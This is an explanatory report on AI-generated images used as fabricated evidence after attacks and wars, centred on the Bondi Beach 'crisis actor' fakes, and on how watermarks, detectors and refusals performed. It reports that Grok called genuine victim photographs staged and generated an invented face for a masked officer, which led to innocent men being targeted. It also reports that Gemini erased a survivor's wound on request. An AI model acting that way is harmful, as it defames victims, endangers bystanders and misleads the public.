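# AI-generated images used as false evidence after attacks and disasters

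## How a false claim gets a picture, and where it can be stopped

In December 2025, after two gunmen killed 15 people at a Hanukkah celebration on Bondi Beach in Sydney, social media users shared an AI-generated picture that seemed to show one of the wounded smiling while a make-up artist painted fake blood on his face. The picture is fabricated evidence, an image made or altered to serve as proof of a false claim about a real event. People now make such images with image models, AI systems that produce a picture from a text request, a supplied photograph, or both. The companies behind the best-known models have added safeguards, including usage rules, refusals and hidden marks. It is easier to tell whether these safeguards work as designed than whether they change what happens to victims or what the public believes.

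### What counts as fabricated evidence

A picture falls under the definition because of what someone uses it to prove, and several similar things fall outside it. One is the miscaptioned image, a real picture shared with a false account of what it shows, or where or when it was taken. After a school shooting in Bend, Oregon, in October 2026, people shared a photograph of the supposed suspect. Lead Stories' *'Atheist Haydn Sophie Dollery' Is NOT The Silver Rail Elementary Shooting Suspect* (2026), a check by an American fact-checking site, traced the photograph to a Virginia sheriff's office website and an unrelated person. Such a post can harm an innocent person as much as a fake can, but no image model was involved, so safeguards on image models could not have stopped it.

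Ordinary edits don't count as fabricated evidence either. Photographers crop, brighten and tidy backgrounds, and some now use AI to do it, without changing what the picture shows about the event. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues, 2026), a study of 112 fact-checks by the British charity Full Fact, calls content "AI-generated" when AI creates some or all of it anew and "AI-altered" when someone manipulates existing material to change its meaning. Both kinds can be fabricated evidence.

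Satire is harder to separate, because a joke loses its context when somebody reposts it. After a mass shooting in Minneapolis in September 2026, people shared an edited picture of a supposed transgender suspect named "Samantha Hyde". State investigators had identified someone else, a 35-year-old man. Lead Stories' *Suspect In Minneapolis Mass Shooting Was NOT Trans Shooter Samantha Hyde* (2026) describes the picture as an apparent parody of a long-running internet joke about the comedian Sam Hyde. For readers who didn't know the joke, the picture worked as fabricated evidence, whatever its maker intended.

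Some AI pictures illustrate something that did happen, so they mislead people about where the image came from but hardly at all about the event. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues judged 18 of their 112 items to be only narrowly inaccurate in this sense, with no broader false understanding to correct. Such pictures are harder to judge when nobody knows yet whether the event took place. In October 2026 people shared a picture of an elderly couple in their underwear beside masked rioters in Paris. According to Lead Stories' *FAKE Image Of Elderly French Couple Robbed Of Clothing* (2026), the image was AI-generated and the robbery itself remained unconfirmed. Nobody looking at the picture that day could tell whether it was a tasteless illustration of a real robbery or fabricated evidence of one that never happened.

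Researchers call false information disinformation when the person spreading it knows it is false, and misinformation when they don't. The same image is often both, because the person who asks a model for a fake make-up scene presumably knows it is fake, while many of the people who share it think it is a real photograph.

### Staging claims before image models

The stories these pictures support are older than AI image generation. A false flag claim is an allegation that a hidden party staged an attack, or carried it out, to blame an opponent. A crisis actor claim is an allegation that a victim is a performer paid to fake injury or grief. The two often appear together, as they did in captions on the Bondi picture, but people can make a false flag claim while accepting that the victims died. Making a crisis actor claim means denying the harm and accusing a particular injured or bereaved person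 of faking it.

False flag theories are old, but the idea that a shooting never happened at all is more recent, as WNYC's *How "Crisis Actor" Became Part of the Conspiracy Lexicon* notes. It took hold after a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut in December 2012. Emergency services hire actors for drills, and Al-Bab's *From Sandy Hook to Syria* (2022) traces the earliest recorded use of "crisis actors" to a Denver acting studio that advertised them for that purpose a few weeks before the shooting. A blogger found the studio's press release and, within days of the attack, speculated that two federal agencies had used such actors to stage it.

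Believers then looked for proof and found only weak evidence, all of it real material that they described falsely. Skeptoid (2013), a podcast on popular myths, described blog posts and videos that matched up look-alikes from different tragedies, seized on early reporting errors that journalists had already admitted, and singled out parents who did not seem tearful enough. Snopes (2018), a fact-checking site, recorded a version in which the "same girl" supposedly appeared at one attack after another. After the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, according to the magazine VICE, people used an unrelated local news story as "proof" that the survivor David Hogg was an actor.

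The broadcaster Alex Jones claimed for years that the Sandy Hook shooting was a hoax. Relatives of eight of the dead and one first responder sued him in Connecticut, and all of them testified to threats and harassment. The Connecticut Court of Appeals' *Lafferty v. Jones* (2024) lists death threats, accusations that the families were actors, and claims that the dead children had never existed or were still alive. An expert for the families estimated that Jones's falsehoods reached at least 550 million people between 2012 and 2018. That figure draws on three platforms, so it presumably counts some people more than once. The jury awarded $965 million in compensatory damages. Vertuno (2026), in *Alex Jones no longer on-the-hook for $50 million*, reported that Jones had conceded at an earlier trial in Texas that the shooting was "100% real", and that by August 2026 the families had not collected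 any money from him.

The false claims about Sandy Hook spread without AI-generated images, which is the best reason to doubt that controlling image models will do much for victims. The case isn't conclusive, because Alex Jones had a broadcasting business and years of airtime to spread those claims. An anonymous account has neither, but a convincing picture might now partly make up for that.

### What image models changed

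In August 2013 a BBC crew filmed children with severe burns arriving at a Syrian hospital after an incendiary bomb hit their school. A British campaigner, Robert Stuart, insisted that the children were pretending, and the Russian channel RT took up the theory. As Al-Bab points out, faking those burns would have needed make-up artists of Hollywood standard. Stuart had no picture of any make-up artists, so he could only point at the BBC's footage and say it looked wrong to him.

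Someone with the same conviction today can use an image model to generate a picture of the make-up artists in seconds. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of image models and false visual evidence, mentions staging, darkroom work and digital editing as earlier ways to fake a photograph. Those methods took skill or time, and usually both. Image models require neither, and because each attempt takes so little effort, a user can discard the failures and post the image that looks right.

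In the simplest case, the user types a description. Most current models start from random visual noise and remove it in steps, each guided by the description, until a picture remains. The people in the picture are usually invented. A model may draw a recognisable head of state from a name alone because it has learned from many photographs of that person, but it has not learned from that many photographs of a particular schoolchild, or of a particular lawyer at a beach party.

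A user can fill that gap by uploading one or more pictures of a real person. The model then reproduces the face, and often the clothes, in a new scene. Wu and colleagues report that Google's Nano Banana Pro model accepts up to fourteen reference pictures and can keep five people consistent across its outputs. Storyboard artists and advertisers want this consistency, but it also lets a forger place the same person in a series of scenes. The resulting pictures match because they share a source, but the match looks like corroboration.

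Most victims are private people until the day of the attack, and within hours their faces and wounds are in the news. RNZ's *Racist and antisemitic false information spreads online following Bondi Beach terrorism attack* reported that the Bondi survivor's bloodied selfie was on X, the social media platform, the same day. Full Fact's *Fake AI image of Bondi Beach victim having blood applied circulates online* (2025) inferred from the matching outfit that the fake was made from genuine pictures of him. Pictures showing that a person was hurt can thus be used to make images that deny it. A company that protects only well-known public figures does little for these victims.

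### From claim to harm

Between the false claim and the damage lie several steps, and each defence acts at a particular one.

1. Someone makes the claim, for instance that an attack was a hoax. The makers of image models have no hold on this step, and the claim often comes before any picture.
2. A user asks a model for a picture that would support the claim. Here the company's usage rule applies, which forbids certain uses, such as deceptive pictures of real people, and gives the company grounds to close an account.
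3. The model generates the picture, unless it or a filter around it declines, which is a refusal. The maker can also add an invisible watermark, a signal in the pixels that a matching detector can read. It can attach signed metadata as well, usually in the C2PA format, a cryptographically signed record of how someone made and edited the file.
4. The user posts the picture with a caption. The caption turns it into evidence, since the same image under the words "AI satire" would prove nothing.
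5. The platform processes the upload. Re-encoding the file can strip its signed metadata, and the platform may or may not add a platform label, a notice telling viewers that the post contains AI-generated material.
6. Journalists, fact-checkers or other users examine the picture. A fact-check compares the claim with independent records of the event and publishes a verdict, typically after the post has begun to spread.
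7. Viewers believe the claim, reject it, or stop trusting pictures of the event altogether. That general doubt gives liars an opening to dismiss genuine evidence as AI-generated, an advantage known as the liar's dividend.
8. Harm follows, to the person in the picture or to the public.

Of the maker's defences, only the usage rule and the refusal can prevent an image from being made. A watermark doesn't change how the image looks to a viewer, so it helps only if someone later runs the right detector and tells people the result. The maker's defences also apply only to its own service, although Google's watermark, SynthID, has covered OpenAI's images as well since May 2026. A user whom one company refuses may turn to another tool or an older method, which is called substitution. Some models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the files and run them privately, outside the developer's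 filters.

Marks and labels also have a limit, because they identify where a file came from, not whether the event it shows took place. Wu and colleagues cite a case in which Chinese authorities detained the publisher of a fabricated video showing a bridge collapse in Chongqing that never happened, even though the post was accurately labelled as AI-generated. A picture with no readable watermark may be a genuine photograph, or it may come from a model that adds no mark. Only a check against the event itself, through witnesses, hospital records or other footage, can show which it is.

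The last steps do not always come in order. Harm to the public depends on enough people believing the claim. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues found that 66 of their 112 items had little or no potential for specific harm. In 24 of those, too few people believed the claim, and in six more, the people who believed it lacked the capacity or motivation to act on it. The other 36 were only narrowly inaccurate or dealt with trivial topics. The researchers were judging potential harm and did not measure actual harm. A victim can be harmed even if only a few people believe the claim, because those few can send threats, and seeing the picture may itself be hurtful. 1News' *'Millimetres from death'* (2025) reports that the Bondi survivor still had bullet fragments in his head when he first saw the fakes. A later correction could not undo that, even if it persuaded most of the public, but a refusal at step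 three might have prevented it if the forger had then given up.

Researchers mostly study one of these steps at a time, and their results are easy to overinterpret. A well-documented case proves that a picture circulated, but not how many others did. AI-related items rose from 8% to 24% of Full Fact's output in about a year, but its staff choose claims that seem worth checking, so the share is a better measure of their work than of what circulates online. The table lists the kinds of evidence that bear on the safeguards.

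| Kind of evidence | Question it can answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Case reports | What happened with one picture, and whom did it hurt? | How often this happens |
| Counts of fact-checks | What share of checked claims involve AI images? | The share among all false claims online |
| Tests of generators | Does a given model refuse a given kind of request? | What people do after a refusal |
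| Laboratory tests | Do watermarks and detectors work under set conditions? | Whether anyone uses them in time |
| Upload audits | Do metadata and labels survive posting on a platform? | Whether viewers notice or care |
| Experiments on people | Does a fake image or a label change belief in a study? | Effects during a real crisis |
| Causal reasoning | Would the false story have spread without the picture? | The exact size of any difference |

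## The Bondi Beach image: one case followed from start to finish

The fake make-up picture from Bondi has left a fuller public record than most fabricated evidence, so the false claim can be traced well after fact-checkers had debunked it. Newsrooms on several continents examined the picture within days and found Google's watermark in it. In mid-2026 a royal commission, Australia's highest form of public inquiry, heard from the man in the picture and questioned a YouTube manager about a video that made the same accusation.

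### From a selfie to a "crisis actor"

The first reports of a gunman came at 6:45 pm on Sunday, 14 December 2025, according to *The Bondi Beach terror attack*, a European Broadcasting Union (EBU) round-up of false claims about the shooting. Arsen Ostrovsky, a lawyer who had moved from Israel a couple of weeks earlier, was at the Hanukkah celebration with his family when a bullet grazed his head. *The Road to Bondi* (Robertson, 2026), an Australian Broadcasting Corporation (ABC) podcast, recounts that he took selfies to show his wife and children he was alive. One appeared on a friend's X account about two hours after the shooting. Ostrovsky, by then wearing a bandage, also gave television interviews at the scene.

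The abuse began with the real photograph. The Standard's *Grok AI misidentifies hero, labels survivor's injuries as fake* reports that NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, found people circulating it with the claim that the survivor was a crisis actor. Others wrote that the blood was ketchup or paint. He later testified that some people had called him a "trauma tourist", according to Ynet's *‘Covered in ketchup’: Sydney terror attack survivor targeted by antisemitic deepfakes*. This was presumably because he had also lived through the Hamas attack on Israel of 7 October 2023. Grok, the chatbot built into X, labelled the genuine photograph "staged" or "fake". NewsGuard thought users made the AI picture to support the crisis actor claim, which would mean the claim came first.

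The picture was circulating by Monday, 15 December, when an X user posted it and claimed that the whole attack was fake and the victims were actors (Thompson, 2025, *It's A Fake Image*). RNZ reported that it appeared late that night on Pravda, a Russian disinformation site, in an article that tied Ostrovsky to "Mossad propaganda", a reference to Israel's foreign intelligence service. Robertson traced the story through far-right Telegram channels, Reddit, Instagram and Russian outlets, and found that it had led people to accuse a survivor of being a hoaxer in under 24 hours.

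According to Full Fact, a single X post of the picture had more than 41,000 likes by 17 December. That figure is a minimum because it excludes likes on other copies, and it doesn't measure how many people believed the picture was real.

### What the picture shows

In the full version of the picture, the man sits on the ground in a bloodstained T-shirt. Make-up brushes and sauce bottles full of fake blood are on a table nearby, and a film crew works in the background. The crew makes the supposed fraud look like an organized production instead of one man's act.

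A close look shows that the picture is fake. *AI image pushes Bondi Beach attack conspiracy* (Driver, 2025), a fact check for the Australian news agency AAP, lists a make-up artist with an extra finger, a camera operator with no left hand, a man whose right hand is a shapeless blob, and two vehicles that merge. RNZ noted tripod legs that cross each other and seem to hover above the ground. But most of these faults are in the background, which was missing from many of the circulating copies, as Gizmodo's *AI Image Falsely Suggests Bondi Beach Terror Attack Was Staged* pointed out. Someone who saw a cropped copy on a phone had far fewer faults to notice, mainly garbled lettering on the shirt, a malformed ear and the odd finger.

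The errors that contradict other footage are more revealing. Ostrovsky's real shirt bore the words "United States Marines" and the Marine Corps emblem. He wore shorts in a live television interview, while the man in the fake wears long trousers. The fake shirt has a heavy stain at the neckline, but Thompson saw only a few scattered drops on the real one. If the make-up session had taken place before the attack, as the captions claimed, that stain should still have been there when the television crews found him. Image models are getting better at hands, but they cannot match footage that the forger never gave them. Comparing images with other footage will therefore remain useful after looking for extra fingers stops working, at least for victims whom somebody filmed.

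### A second fake, made from a hospital photograph

On 16 December the Israeli embassy posted photographs of Ostrovsky in a hospital bed, his head bandaged, with Israel's ambassador standing beside him. Somebody then used AI to edit out the bandage. In another AAP check, *Wounded Bondi survivor again being targeted with AI-generated images*, Elmas (2025) found the edited image on X next to a similar photograph with the bandage on. According to the caption, Ostrovsky had no bandage and no wound when he didn't know he was being photographed. The post had nearly a million views. An Instagram user offered the same edit as evidence that Ostrovsky was a crisis actor.

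This forgery is less dramatic than the make-up scene and probably harder to catch. The bed, the ambassador and both men's poses are real, so the model had few details to generate and few chances to make errors. Elmas pointed to an unnaturally smooth face and a missing coil in the cord behind Ostrovsky's head, which few people scrolling past would notice. The original, which the embassy had already published, and Google's watermark in the edited version confirmed that the image had been altered.

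AAP's checkers also gave the original photograph to Google's Gemini chatbot and requested the same change. Gemini produced a strikingly similar picture. This was a single trial, but it shows that a mainstream product erased a victim's visible injury on request within four days of the attack, when a refusal would have mattered. Elmas reported that it was still unclear who had made either fake.

There were other images, including one reported by Ynet that showed Ostrovsky covered in blood and holding an Oscar. It seems meant more as mockery than as proof, but it repeats the same accusation.

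### What the checking tools reported

Since November 2025, the public had been able to use Gemini to check pictures for Google's SynthID watermark. Gizmodo did so on 16 December and found the mark in the make-up picture. AAP, Full Fact and the ABC journalists whose report RNZ carried also found it with Google's tools. The mark had survived in these copies even though people had already posted and reposted them.

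Gizmodo tested the same picture on several chatbots and three free AI-image detectors, and all of them got it wrong. But *Did Israeli Lawyer Fake Injuries at Bondi Beach Terror Attack?*, a fact-check by the Indian outlet The Quint, reports correct answers from two detectors, and the Spanish broadcaster RTVE got similar results.

| Tool | Who reported the result | Verdict on the make-up picture |
|---|---|---|
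| Google's SynthID checks | Gizmodo, Driver, Full Fact, RNZ | Made or edited with Google AI |
| Grok | Gizmodo, Full Fact | Consistent with a real photo |
| ChatGPT | Gizmodo | Real, from a film or TV set |
| Claude | Gizmodo | Real, from a film or TV set |
| Copilot | Gizmodo | Real |
| "SiteEngine" | Gizmodo | 9% chance of AI |
| WasItAI | Gizmodo | "Quite confident" that no AI was involved |
| MyDetector | Gizmodo | 99.4% chance of being real |
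| Hive Moderation | The Quint | 78.3% likely AI |
| SightEngine | The Quint | 97% likely AI |
| Detectors used by RTVE | EBU | High likelihood of AI |

ChatGPT and Claude both correctly described the picture as showing a make-up artist at work on a film or television set, but they wrongly concluded that the scene had actually taken place. The scene is plausible, since fake blood is ordinary on a film set. ChatGPT cited "natural human anatomy" as one reason for believing the picture, although the make-up artist in it has an extra finger.

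The AI detectors gave conflicting results. Gizmodo's "SiteEngine" may well be a misspelling of SightEngine, in which case the same tool rated the picture 9% likely to be AI for one newsroom and 97% for another. A different crop or a more heavily compressed copy might explain the gap. Either way, anyone who tried enough detectors that week could have found support for either verdict.

Every SynthID check found the watermark, but Google has told Full Fact that the mark can't distinguish a wholly new image from a real photograph that someone has altered. A believer could therefore accept the watermark and still insist that the make-up session took place and that someone had only touched up a photograph of it. That objection is worth considering because the hospital picture was an altered photograph, but the trousers, the stain and the lettering rule it out for the make-up image.

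### How the wrong answers became evidence

People who already believed the attack was staged could quote the checking tools as evidence. The Pravda article on the night of 15 December set the fake beside a screenshot of a detector result that rated it "100 per cent human". Full Fact found an X user sharing another screenshot that showed an "AI generated probability" of 0%. Gizmodo described an account with a blue tick posting detector screenshots and arguing that the surroundings looked like Bondi Beach. X sells blue ticks and gives their holders more prominent placement in replies. Other users posted ChatGPT's replies as proof.

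A screenshot like this is persuasive because it seems to come from a neutral instrument. Google's tool looks for a signal that Google itself put in the image, while the detectors estimate from appearance, so "Made with Google AI" is much stronger evidence than "100 per cent human". To someone who doesn't know how the tools work, though, the two results seem to cancel out, and explaining the difference takes far longer than reading the screenshot.

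The fact-checks also came at least a day too late to reach the first audience before the false verdicts did, though they were quick by the usual standards of fact-checking. The Pravda article came out late on 15 December. AAP's first check and Gizmodo's tests are from 16 December. The OECD's *AI-Generated Image Fuels Misinformation After Bondi Beach Attack* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, dates BBC Verify's check to the 16th as well and a further check of the "crisis actor" images to the 19th.

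Grok called the fake picture real and cast doubt on the real one, and both errors helped the hoax. The second error lasted longer. Wise (2025), in *Article headline baselessly claims Bondi Beach attack conspiracy*, examined a story that The People's Voice, an American misinformation site, had published under a headline about leaked documents. The story contained no documents, but it did include a reply from Grok. A user had asked whether an image of Ostrovsky covered in blood appeared staged, and Grok answered that it did appear "staged or fake". No watermark could have helped, because the picture was a genuine photograph. When Agence France-Presse asked xAI, Grok's developer, about the chatbot's false answers on the attack, it received an automated message reading "Legacy Media Lies."

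### Ostrovsky's complaints and the platforms' replies

On 16 December, the day of his surgery, Ostrovsky wrote on X that he would not dignify the images with a response. Two days later he was back at Bondi, telling reporters that social media companies had an "incredible onus" to stamp out hate (Wong, *'Millimetres from death': Bondi survivor fights AI lies*).

He gave evidence to the Royal Commission on Antisemitism and Social Cohesion on 29 June 2026. The exhibits in the commission's *Hearing Day 1* (2026) include his selfie, a collection of deepfakes and altered photographs, and his reports to X and YouTube. He described a "relentless tsunami" of online hatred that he tried to block out and couldn't. He recalled hearing nothing back from either platform after reporting the fakes, according to Stephenson, in *US social platform tells anti-Semitism inquiry it will ‘publish whatever it likes’*.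 A later article by Jackson and Stephenson, *Elon Musk’s X slammed by Bondi commission for ‘double standards’*, says both companies confirmed receipt but did nothing more.

Meta took the images down from Facebook and Instagram after Ostrovsky contacted an acquaintance who headed the company's policy work on Israel and the Jewish diaspora. Most people targeted by such forgeries have no such contact. CyberWell, an Israeli group that monitors online antisemitism, told the commission that platforms removed just over half of the posts it escalated as a trusted partner, while the rate for ordinary users' reports could be as low as 9 to 21% (Kohn, 2026, *Content platforms grilled over online antisemitism*). These figures cover antisemitic posts in general, but they suggest that Meta responded better to Ostrovsky than it would have to a stranger.

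Only YouTube gave a detailed public defence of leaving up a video containing a false claim about Ostrovsky. In the video, four men call him "very crisis actor-ish", mention make-up, describe him as an "intelligence asset" with a theatre degree, and label the massacre a false flag. According to AP's *YouTube defends video that falsely claims Sydney massacre survivor is crisis actor* (2026), Rachel Lord, a policy manager for Google, which owns YouTube, told the commission on 7 July that staff at "quite senior levels" had reviewed the video and that it met the platform's standards.

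Her explanation depended on what YouTube counts as denial. The policy forbids hatred against victims of a major violent event, including by denying that the event happened. De Silva's *'Really serious': YouTube slammed over Bondi video* quotes Lord as saying that reviewers applying it look for "denial that the event took place or that people died". Kohn's account of the same evidence describes a slightly wider test, under which YouTube removes videos denying that people were harmed but leaves up those that question the motives behind an attack. The difference matters to someone like Ostrovsky, because a speaker could concede that 15 people died, accuse one survivor of painting on his wound, and still stay within the narrower rule. It is hard to see how the video passed the wider test.

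Richard Lancaster, the barrister leading the commission's evidence, argued that the video plainly promoted hatred of a man for being a victim, which the same policy prohibits. He also put it to Lord that the men attacked Ostrovsky as a Jewish Australian. Lord replied that they had not used "Zionist" as a code word for Jews, and that in its original meaning the word doesn't describe a protected group. Lancaster called the outcome a "really serious deficiency" in the guidelines. Lord conceded that "absolutely nothing would happen" if somebody reported the video again, according to Australian Jewish News' *Platforms can't measure antisemitism*.

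Google's tools produced the fake picture, its watermark exposed it, and its video service continued to carry the accusation that the picture had been used to support. The watermark had no bearing on the video, which showed men talking. Nothing that reporters quoted from the transcript depends on the AI image.

X gave no reasons. Lancaster told the closing session in July that the commission had written to the company more than once and received only an acknowledgement, according to Australian Jewish News' *X’s ‘licence’ to operate in Australia questioned*. X had been far more active in a separate dispute over footage of people who died at Bondi. Australian authorities had refused the video a classification, which bars anyone from publishing it, and X challenged the decision and lost at first instance. It argued that notorious images of historical and political significance remain available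 online, and attached many pages of Holocaust photographs as examples. Lancaster questioned whether a company that behaved this way had a "social licence" to operate in Australia.

These are a barrister's submissions, and the commissioner, Virginia Bell, has yet to publish her conclusions. She asked for a few extra days so that her final report would not overshadow the first anniversary of the attack (Royal Commission on Antisemitism and Social Cohesion, *Australian Government extends reporting deadline to 18 December 2026*, 2026).

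### What a refusal could have changed

Google's watermark worked as intended. It stayed readable, and several newsrooms detected it and published the result within three days of the attack. The accusation still continued in Grok's replies, the People's Voice story and the YouTube video. The watermark may have helped anyway, since some people who saw the fact-checks may have changed their minds or decided not to share the picture, but nobody appears to have measured that.

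It is harder to judge whether a refusal would have done better, because Google's tools did not refuse and we can't observe what would have happened if they had. Much of the hoax would have survived. People had made the crisis actor claim about the real selfie, and the wider false flag story also relied on supposed evidence that did not come from image models, such as Google Trends charts that seemed to show people in Israel searching for a gunman's name before the attack. Google told the ABC's journalists that such spikes can be statistical noise for very rare search terms, and the journalists produced similar spikes for Mongolia, Japan and Kenya. EBU found that posts making the Trends claim had hundreds of thousands of views.

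However, the make-up picture appeared to show the fraud being committed, which a chart or a remark about ketchup could not do. It may have persuaded people who would have ignored the rest. The like counts can't settle this because they don't separate people the picture convinced from people who were already convinced and enjoyed seeing the claim illustrated. It is also not known whether the forger would have given up after a refusal or turned to another tool.

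Without the two pictures, Ostrovsky would have had somewhat less distress, but he would still have read the posts about ketchup before his operation.

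## Other documented cases, grouped by what the fake was meant to prove

Whoever made the Bondi make-up picture wanted to prove that an attack was staged. People have also used false pictures to name a culprit, to justify or dramatise a military strike, to discredit photographs of real victims, and to sharpen a scene that cameras recorded poorly. The purpose affects what a safeguard can do, because showing that a picture is AI-generated refutes some of these claims but does little to refute others. In one case from Gaza, it nearly confirms what the forger wanted people to believe.

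### Pictures of an attack being staged

On 13 July 2024 a gunman tried to kill Donald Trump at a campaign rally. Evan Vucci of the Associated Press photographed Trump surrounded by three Secret Service agents with neutral expressions. By the next day people on X were sharing a version in which the agents smiled, often as evidence that the attempt was staged. DFRLab's *How AI tools fueled online conspiracy theories after Trump assassination attempt*, a case study by the Atlantic Council's disinformation researchers, quotes a user who joked that the agents couldn't keep a straight face, in a post with more than 260,000 views.

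It isn't clear that AI was involved. The detection tool TrueMedia found substantial evidence of manipulation but couldn't distinguish AI from ordinary photo editing, either of which can change a mouth.

Anyone could expose the doctored picture by comparing it with the original, but Meta's systems mistakenly applied the fact-check to some copies of the real one as well. A company spokesperson admitted the mistake to conservative influencers on X. Over a month, DFRLab counted 5,340 posts on X that mentioned both "Secret Service" and "smiling", with 1.94 million views in total. Nearly half of the posts appeared on 14 July, and a smaller burst on 29 July probably followed the news of Meta's error. The total probably includes complaints about Meta and some debunkings, so it is a poor measure of how many people believed the smiles were real.

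The theory didn't depend on the altered picture either. One post, which had more than 428,000 views when DFRLab recorded it, relied on Grok's answer to whether the gunman's appearance in an old BlackRock video could be a coincidence. Grok rated the odds of a coincidence as extremely low, and the user concluded that the attack was "an inside job".

An image posted on X in May 2025 showed the supposed staging directly, as the Bondi picture did, rather than relying on viewers to interpret a smile. It seemed to show Palestinian women and children in Gaza crying on demand for a cameraman amid rubble, with a boom microphone in the scene. Schenk (2025), in *AI-Generated Image Shows Women And Children Crying On Demand For A Cameraman*, reported that at least two AI-image detectors judged it AI-generated and that some of the people had extra limbs. The limbs are the better evidence, because detectors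 contradicted one another over the Bondi picture. The people in the Gaza image appear to be invented, so a rule against depicting identifiable victims would not have covered them, even though the accusation falls on every real person filmed grieving in Gaza.

### A face for the culprit

On 7 January 2026 an officer of ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis. He wore a mask in the eyewitness videos, so X users asked Grok to "unmask" him, and it produced a picture of a man without a mask. An image model can only invent a plausible lower face to match the visible eyes, and many different faces would fit. Hany Farid, an image forensics specialist at the University of California, Berkeley, warned in NPR's *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* (2026) that such enhancement tends to "hallucinate facial details".

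The name Steve Grove started circulating with the picture that evening, and NPR could not immediately establish where the name came from. By the next morning, people were directing their anger at two men called Steve Grove. One was the publisher of the Minnesota Star Tribune, which suspected a coordinated disinformation campaign. The other owned a gun shop in Missouri and woke to find his Facebook page under attack. *Viral AI images spur false claims about ICE agent* (Tuquero, 2026) reports that he told a local newspaper he didn't work for ICE and had "20 inches of hair", and told PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, that he had never been to Minnesota. Journalists soon identified the officer as someone else.

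The origin of this case is unusually clear because users made their requests to Grok in public. If Grok had refused, it would not have produced the invented face, but the name would still have been enough to find both men. The face may have made the name seem verified. People also spread false evidence without using image models. *Minneapolis shooting prompts spread of misrepresented and fabricated images online* (Goldin, 2026), an Associated Press fact check, describes photographs wrongly identified as showing Good and images misrepresented as showing that the officer had a Nazi tattoo.

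The "Samantha Hyde" picture from the Minneapolis shooting of 2 September 2026 is a weaker example of AI use. An X account styled as a news channel posted it with the claim that police had identified the gunman's corpse as that of a trans woman. Fact-checkers at Lead Stories pointed to unnaturally smooth skin, blonde hair laid over the original head and a softened jawline, which they attributed to a face filter or traditional editing software. Their findings showed digital alteration but not the use of an image model. The real suspect's name refuted the account's claim. Saxena (2026) reported in *3 dead including suspect in Minneapolis shooting*, for the German broadcaster DW, that the motive was still unclear the next day, which left room for people to infer one from a picture of a trans suspect.

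Some fake images show the real suspect. After a gunman killed three people at an In-N-Out restaurant in Idaho on 1 August 2026, police named a 24-year-old suspect, who had also died. Social media users then shared several versions of a photograph that supposedly showed him holding a weapon. Tuquero (2026), in *Alleged images of In-N-Out gunman Chad Williams have signs of AI manipulation*, judged that someone had probably altered them with AI. Such a picture misleads people much less than the Hyde one did, because it accuses the man police had named.

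### Schools in the Iran war

The day before the United States and Israel began bombing Iran in February 2026, social media users shared an AI-generated picture showing military equipment at Karimian Elementary School in Isfahan. The picture still carried the visible mark that Google's Gemini adds to its images. The school replied that the equipment could not fit on its premises, and fact-checkers in the Iranian diaspora confirmed that the picture was fake, according to The Atlantic's *The Fog of AI*.

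On 28 February a strike hit a different school, Shajareh Tayyebeh, in the southern city of Minab. Iranian authorities reported around 170 deaths, including at least 110 schoolchildren (Alimardani and Rigot, *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War*, Carnegie Endowment, 2026). A preliminary American military investigation concluded that US forces were most likely responsible.

The Atlantic argues that the Isfahan fake had primed audiences to see a school as a legitimate target. This would require people to have seen the picture before they heard about Minab and to have applied the same idea to the school there. Some may have, but the Minab school had also once been part of a naval compound, which walled it off in 2016, and this gave anyone defending the strike a real fact to distort. Forensic Architecture, a research group that reconstructs attacks from images, later built a three-dimensional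 model of the school from photographs and videos on its website. In Democracy Now!'s *Trump Says Images of Bombed Iran School Could Be “AI*, the group's researcher Samaneh Moafi said they had checked every room and found none hidden for another use.

On 15 March, two weeks after the strike, an X user revived the accusation about schools with a video that supposedly showed members of Iran's Revolutionary Guards hiding in a school courtyard because they thought Israel wouldn't bomb it. Malashenko (2026) established in *Video Of School Courtyard Does NOT Show IRGC Members Being Bombed* that somebody had used AI to make the clip from a photograph taken before the war.

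Fakes also came from people who wanted to publicise the deaths. On the day of the strike, Iran's embassy in Austria posted a picture of a blood-spattered schoolbag and linked it to Minab. EBU's *AI on the frontlines* reports that Google's detector found a SynthID watermark in the picture. On 3 March, X users began sharing a picture of rows of small shrouded bodies with framed portraits on top, captioned as the children's funeral. Full Fact named the UK MP Zarah Sultana among those who posted it, and BOOM, an Indian fact-checking site, showed a post in which another UK MP, Chris Hazzard, said the picture belonged on every front page.

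Siwei Lyu, a forensics researcher at the University at Buffalo, told Full Fact that several shrouds bore the same portrait and that others showed only a smear instead of a face. Press photographs of the real funeral showed a different setting. The account that apparently first posted the picture later admitted that it was AI-generated and said it had shared it "symbolically", according to Malashenko (2026), in *Image Of Bodies Wrapped In White Fabric Does NOT Show Mass Funeral*.

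Children had died in the bombing, so the fake schoolbag and funeral pictures did not mislead people about that. Any harm they did came from making genuine evidence easier to doubt. When Iran's foreign minister posted a genuine photograph of freshly dug graves, some diaspora opposition accounts immediately called it AI-generated. Mahsa Alimardani, who works for the human rights organisation Witness, said that the exposed fakes gave "ammunition" to people who denied the bombing. Tuquero (2026) quoted her email in a PolitiFact article on Iranian influence operations. That summer a Fox News interviewer asked Trump about images of American missile fragments at the site. Trump replied that it was "also possible that those images that you have are AI-generated", as Democracy Now! recorded.

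The fakes plausibly made such denials easier, but the link is hard to show. Trump didn't mention any particular fake, and the people who rejected the grave photograph may have distrusted the Iranian government anyway. Grok also supported the denials by telling users for hours that a genuine photograph of the destroyed school was an old one from Kabul, according to EBU, and by calling the media reports a hoax.

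### Making real victims look fake

On 1 April 2024, after Israeli troops withdrew from Al-Shifa hospital in Gaza, the photographer Mahmoud Shalha took a picture there of an injured young man in a wheelchair. Someone later altered the picture to give the man a third leg. Tahaqaq, a Palestinian fact-checking group, traced the original and found pro-Israeli accounts sharing the altered version with jokes about a divine miracle. Others offered it as proof that pictures of Palestinian victims are fake, a long-standing accusation known as "Pallywood".

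The sources disagree about how the forger altered the photograph. Alimardani and Rigot write that unknown people manipulated it with AI. *Viral photo of injured 'three-legged' Gazan man is edited* (Shah, 2024), a check published two weeks after the hospital picture was taken, says that the image was altered but not generated using AI. Both could be right if an AI tool added only the leg. The available evidence shows only that the photograph was digitally altered.

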